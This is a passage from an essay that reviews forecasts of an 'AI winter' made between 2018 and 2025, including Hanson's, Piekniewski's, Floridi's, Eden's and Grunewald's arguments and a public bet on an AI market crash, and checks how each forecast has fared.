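| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Winter almost certain, perhaps soon | None | Technical limits | No winter, though he was right about delays to self-driving cars |
| Mind Matters, November 2018 | Winter is coming | None | Past cycles, technical limits | No winter |
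| thomasnield, December 2018 | Winter in two to five years | December 2023 | Technical limits | Failed |
| Bayesian Investor, December 2019 | 10% chance of a clear decline, 50% of an ambiguous result | About the end of 2024 | Trends in funding and computing | No clear decline |
| Floridi, February 2020 | A new winter "is coming" | None | Past cycles | No winter |
| AI Futures, 2021 | Winter likely "sooner or later" | None | Past cycles | Cannot fail |
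| Eden, 2023 | Another winter is looming | None | Technical limits, finances | No winter |
| Grunewald, March 2023 | 5% chance that yearly investment falls by half | 2030 | Technical progress, demand | Open |
| Marcus, June 2024 | Possible first sign of a winter | None | Finances | Total spending rose |
| Duarte, September 2024 | The bubble may be starting to burst | None | Finances, slow adoption | Total spending rose |
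| Remmelt, April 2025 | A crash is likely within five years | April 2030 | Finances | Open |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch, May 2025 | Bet on a crash, at odds that imply a 1 in 6 chance | End of 2026 | Finances | No crash, and almost no way left for one to count |
| ITOps Times, 2025 | Winter "inevitable" if progress in design and hardware falls behind | None | Technical limits | Condition not met |

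### Hanson and the largest pipes

Hanson asked his readers to imagine an innovation in pipes. Suppose a city spends $80 million a year on small pipes and $20 million on its largest ones. An invention that halves the cost of every pipe saves the city $50 million a year. One that does so only for the largest pipes makes a more impressive demonstration but saves $10 million.

He thought deep learning worked best on large problems with huge amounts of data and expensive specialists, while most of the value in business prediction came from small, simple problems. He quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms asking for advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". (Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is more than two centuries old.) He concluded that managers who followed the fashion would waste money on methods that didn't suit their problems.

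A well-known 2013 study had estimated that computers might take over 47% of American jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if this were beginning, companies should already be earning huge new revenues from prediction, but he was hearing that most attempts produced less value than the old methods. He thought that even self-driving cars would not be enough to show that this time was different, because ten more occupations as large as driving would have to disappear in the same period.

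The "also" in Hanson's title refers to earlier busts, but his argument doesn't use them. By 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was also taking the outside view, and found the current boom no different from previous ones.

Hanson forecast that the AI boom would end "soon", but ten years later it has not. His broader claim, that this technology would not remake the world economy in two decades, runs until 2036 and could still prove right. He was probably wrong about the boom because he assumed that AI would remain a tool for making predictions from a company's own data. A chatbot can draft a letter or fix a short program for a firm that has almost no data, so language models are useful to such firms too. How much money they save those firms is still unclear.

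Hanson is also credited with a failed prediction that he says he never made. McCluskey reported in 2019 that Hanson had predicted a 20% fall in the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, within a year, then added a note that this account was not exactly right. In a discussion titled *Another AI winter*, Hanson explained that conference organisers had asked speakers to suggest topics for other people to forecast, and that this was his suggestion. Another participant thought Hanson had implied a chance of at least 50% but couldn't recall him saying so.

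### Piekniewski and the limits of deep learning

Piekniewski's post of May 2018 drew nearly a quarter of a million views in five months. VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) is a reprint of it. He made two technical arguments:

- Bigger networks were not proportionally better. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Piekniewski doubted that networks a thousand times larger were even a hundred times as capable. On his reading of a chart from OpenAI, image recognition had stopped improving at about 100 times AlexNet's computing power.
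- Self-driving cars were failing. In Californian tests, cars with Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without a human taking over, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after spending several seconds trying to classify what it saw.

He also offered weaker evidence. He counted how often the AI researcher Andrew Ng posted on Twitter and found that it had dropped from 0.80 times a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. He took this as a sign of fading confidence, but Ng may just have been busy.

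Piekniewski compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to date. In an update that October, he wrote that hype is a "lagging indicator", so a sold-out conference was not evidence against him. That may be true, but it makes the forecast very hard to test, because no change in attendance can count against it if growth precedes a collapse and decline is the collapse itself.

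Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had argued that engineers would increasingly train software on examples instead of writing it by hand. Piekniewski also said this reminded him of Japan's Fifth Generation project, and he was "pretty certain" it would end the same way. It didn't, and companies now build their leading AI systems by training very large networks on examples.

He was right that self-driving cars would be late. The update quotes a source at General Motors who said that nothing was on schedule. But even self-driving companies kept attracting money. Grunewald cites figures of more than $12 billion in funding for them in 2021, above the average for the previous decade, so it would have been wrong to infer a bust from the delays.

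Piekniewski was more willing than most forecasters to correct himself in public. His update said that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult video game. Three days later, he added that OpenAI had apparently solved it.

### Floridi and the turning seasons

Floridi comes closest to forecasting a winter from the cycle alone. In February 2020 he wrote, "The trouble with seasonal metaphors is that they are cyclical", and said that anyone who says AI has survived one winter should expect the next. His source for the earlier winters is Wikipedia's poorly supported account.

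A metaphor is a poor reason to expect another AI winter. If McDermott's colleagues had talked about an "AI drought" in 1984, nobody would think that droughts have to alternate with floods. Floridi also has a better argument, that people keep exaggerating because they find the dream of a machine that does everything for them irresistible. That could explain repeated booms, but it is little help in predicting when one will end.

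He also defines winter very loosely, as a time when people give up their wilder speculations, investments "become more discerning" and journalists move on to another subject. Investors can be more discerning and still spend more than ever. Journalists did not move on, especially not after OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years later.

Some researchers expected something milder than a winter. In The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019), Jeff Bigham of Carnegie Mellon University predicts an "AI autumn", with a harvest of useful products after the hype. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the same term, according to Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020). They were right to expect useful products, but most of the hype was still to come.

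Floridi has since written about an AI bubble rather than a winter. DirectIndustry (2024) reports that he published *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble* that September. This is a different claim, because investors can lose money in a bubble while the technology keeps spreading, as happened with the railways.

### Eden's case and Grunewald's reply

Eden gave three reasons to expect a winter in 2023. AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand. They would not get much better, because the world could supply at most about 100 times more computing power. And they would not make much profit, since a ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search.

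Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and noted that a winter would put him out of a job, defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%, but cautioned that the estimate rested only on the work he had done for a blog post.

He accepted the standard history of two winters and looked for their cause. Wikipedia lists many, and he thought the main one was that AI had failed to produce impressive results. If it had, he argued, investors would have paid for it even in a recession. He therefore asked whether modern systems would meet investors' expectations. He did not use the history to calculate a base rate. Two winters in the 67 years up to 2023 imply a chance of about 18% that another would begin before 2030, if the rate is constant.

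The history supports Grunewald's explanation less well than he thought, because DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative lost funding even though some of its AI work was going well. But today's AI companies have paying customers as well as sponsors, so his explanation is more plausible for the present boom than for the earlier booms he drew it from.

On reliability, Grunewald argued that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, where it will always fail often, and forget the tasks it has mastered. As an example, he used sorting lists of single-digit numbers, which another researcher had tested on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 sorted 10 out of 50 lists of five numbers and none of the 50 lists of ten. About two years later, Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten numbers, and it sorted all five. Five lists is a tiny sample, but the improvement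 is too large to be luck.

He thought driving was harder because it combines many tasks, and failing at any of them can ruin the trip. If a journey takes 50 separate skills and a car performs each correctly 99% of the time, the car will complete only about 60% of its journeys without a mistake. He considered this a minor reason to expect a winter, since a mistake in a draft email does much less harm than one on a motorway.

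As for profit, Grunewald estimated that better chips alone halve the cost of running a model about every two years, which would close the gap Eden described with Google search in three to six years. Revenue has since far exceeded the $1 billion that OpenAI was then forecasting for 2024. But Eden's claim was about profit, and costs have also grown enormously, so he may yet be right.

Grunewald's definition of an AI winter is too broad. According to his footnotes, corporate investment in AI apparently fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, one percentage point short of his threshold, but people don't remember 2015 as a winter. A reader objected that the dot-com crash would probably meet the definition, though he wouldn't call the years after it an "internet winter". The reader put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30%. Grunewald agreed in the comments that his threshold included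 more than most people mean by "winter".

The boom's growth makes the problem worse, because the four largest builders could halve this year's capital expenditure and still spend well above their 2024 total.

The forecast stays open until 2030, and even then the result may be only weak evidence for choosing between Grunewald's 5% and the 18% from counting winters. If no winter comes, the evidence favours Grunewald by only 1.16 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 95% chance, compared with 82% from the count. If one does come, the evidence favours the count by 3.6 to 1.

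### Bets and forecasting sites

Money at stake forces people to say what they mean. Under the terms of Remmelt's bet with Marcus Abramovitch, Abramovitch pays $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, and Remmelt pays $5,000 if it doesn't. A crash requires at least two of three things:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
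- Nvidia's revenue from data centres is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Both AI companies have far exceeded their thresholds, so at most the Nvidia condition could still be met. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Abramovitch says he has asked for payment and would happily make a similar bet again.

Remmelt had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 8, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving (*All of Remmelt's Comments + Replies*). At that probability, his expected loss was about $1,250.

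Remmelt lost a bet with very demanding terms. OpenAI's reported revenue rate could halve five times and still be above the threshold, so he could have lost even if the market had suffered a severe crash. The result is good evidence that customers did not disappear, but weak evidence about whether investment fell.

Forecasting sites have had the same trouble with definitions. Three weeks after Piekniewski's post, Anthony (2018) posted *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* on Metaculus, a site where users compete to make accurate predictions. The question was what value a numerical index would have at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632 and the result was −0.5. An index avoids arguments about the word "winter", but most people who ask about an AI winter want a yes-or-no answer.

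In another Metaculus question, 74 forecasters expected yearly investment in AI companies to reach $632 billion in 2025 and $1.94 trillion in 2032, measured in 2021 dollars, or growth of about 17% a year. These forecasts don't rule out a bust between those years, because investment could halve in 2028 and recover by 2032.

In the discussion of *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, one user asks whether it would count if some companies paused and the best systems then failed to improve for twelve months. Another user guesses that it would. By that definition, a stall in progress could count as a winter even if funding didn't fall.

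### Forecasts that need no history

Some people expect AI to slow down for reasons that don't depend on its past winters. McCluskey wrote in 2019 that the computing power used in AI research was growing at an "obviously unsustainable" rate, and that this "almost guarantees" slower progress over the next few years. He also said he would bet that researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019.

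He was right about the spending, but whether progress slowed is harder to judge. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all appeared in the next four years, which doesn't look much like a slowdown. But a reader of Grunewald's post pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI took nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with about one year for each earlier step.

The same reasoning can produce a slowdown around 2030. Grunewald assumed that spending on the largest training runs doubles every six to ten months until it reaches a ceiling of $10 billion, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years. He was estimating when AI might transform the economy, but his assumptions also show what happens at the ceiling:

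1. Take the middle of each range. Spending grows about 2.8-fold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.35-fold, so the largest training runs use about 3.8 times more computing power each year.
2. Once spending stops growing, only the 1.35 is left.
3. If the largest run cost $100 million in early 2023, spending reaches $10 billion in mid-2027. With a ceiling of $100 billion, it gets there in late 2029.

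Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, and companies might raise the ceiling again. But a forecast like this depends on a stated condition, so anyone can check it by watching training budgets. It also predicts a stall, not necessarily a bust, because companies could hold their training budgets flat and keep selling the models they already had.

The ITOps Times article gives a similar condition for a winter, that progress in design and hardware fails to keep up with the growing complexity of AI systems. It also warns that high-quality text for training is running out. But it uses "winter" to mean a slowdown in development, which leads readers to mistake a forecast of a stall for a forecast of a bust.

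### Did the historical pattern mislead people?

The sample is too small to tell whether forecasts based on past winters did worse than the others. The clearest failure, Nield's, was based on technical limits, and the bet that Remmelt has all but lost was about money. Floridi, AI Futures and Mind Matters relied mainly on the pattern of past winters, and their forecasts have a better record only because none gave a date by which it could fail.

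All the forecasts in the table are about the same boom, so together they are closer to one test than to a dozen separate ones. Piekniewski, Nield and Floridi gave different reasons, but they all look premature because the boom kept growing, and they would all look wise if it had collapsed in 2022.

The optimists have the same problem. Despite its title, *AI Winter Sets In*, apparently from 2019, reported "little sign of impending winter" and pointed to AI's growing revenue. That was a good forecast made for a good reason, but it is only one forecast. The programmer Carlos Fenollosa goes much further, calling a winter like the earlier ones "pretty much impossible" because researchers who lost their funding would turn to making smaller, more efficient models. That is a reason to doubt that a bust would stall research, but funding could still collapse.

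The technical forecasts had the advantage that readers could check each claim separately. By 2023, readers of Piekniewski's post could see that he had been right about the delays to self-driving cars and wrong about larger networks, and could adjust their expectations without waiting for the boom to end. Floridi's editorial gave readers only an analogy with the seasons, which they couldn't check in this way.
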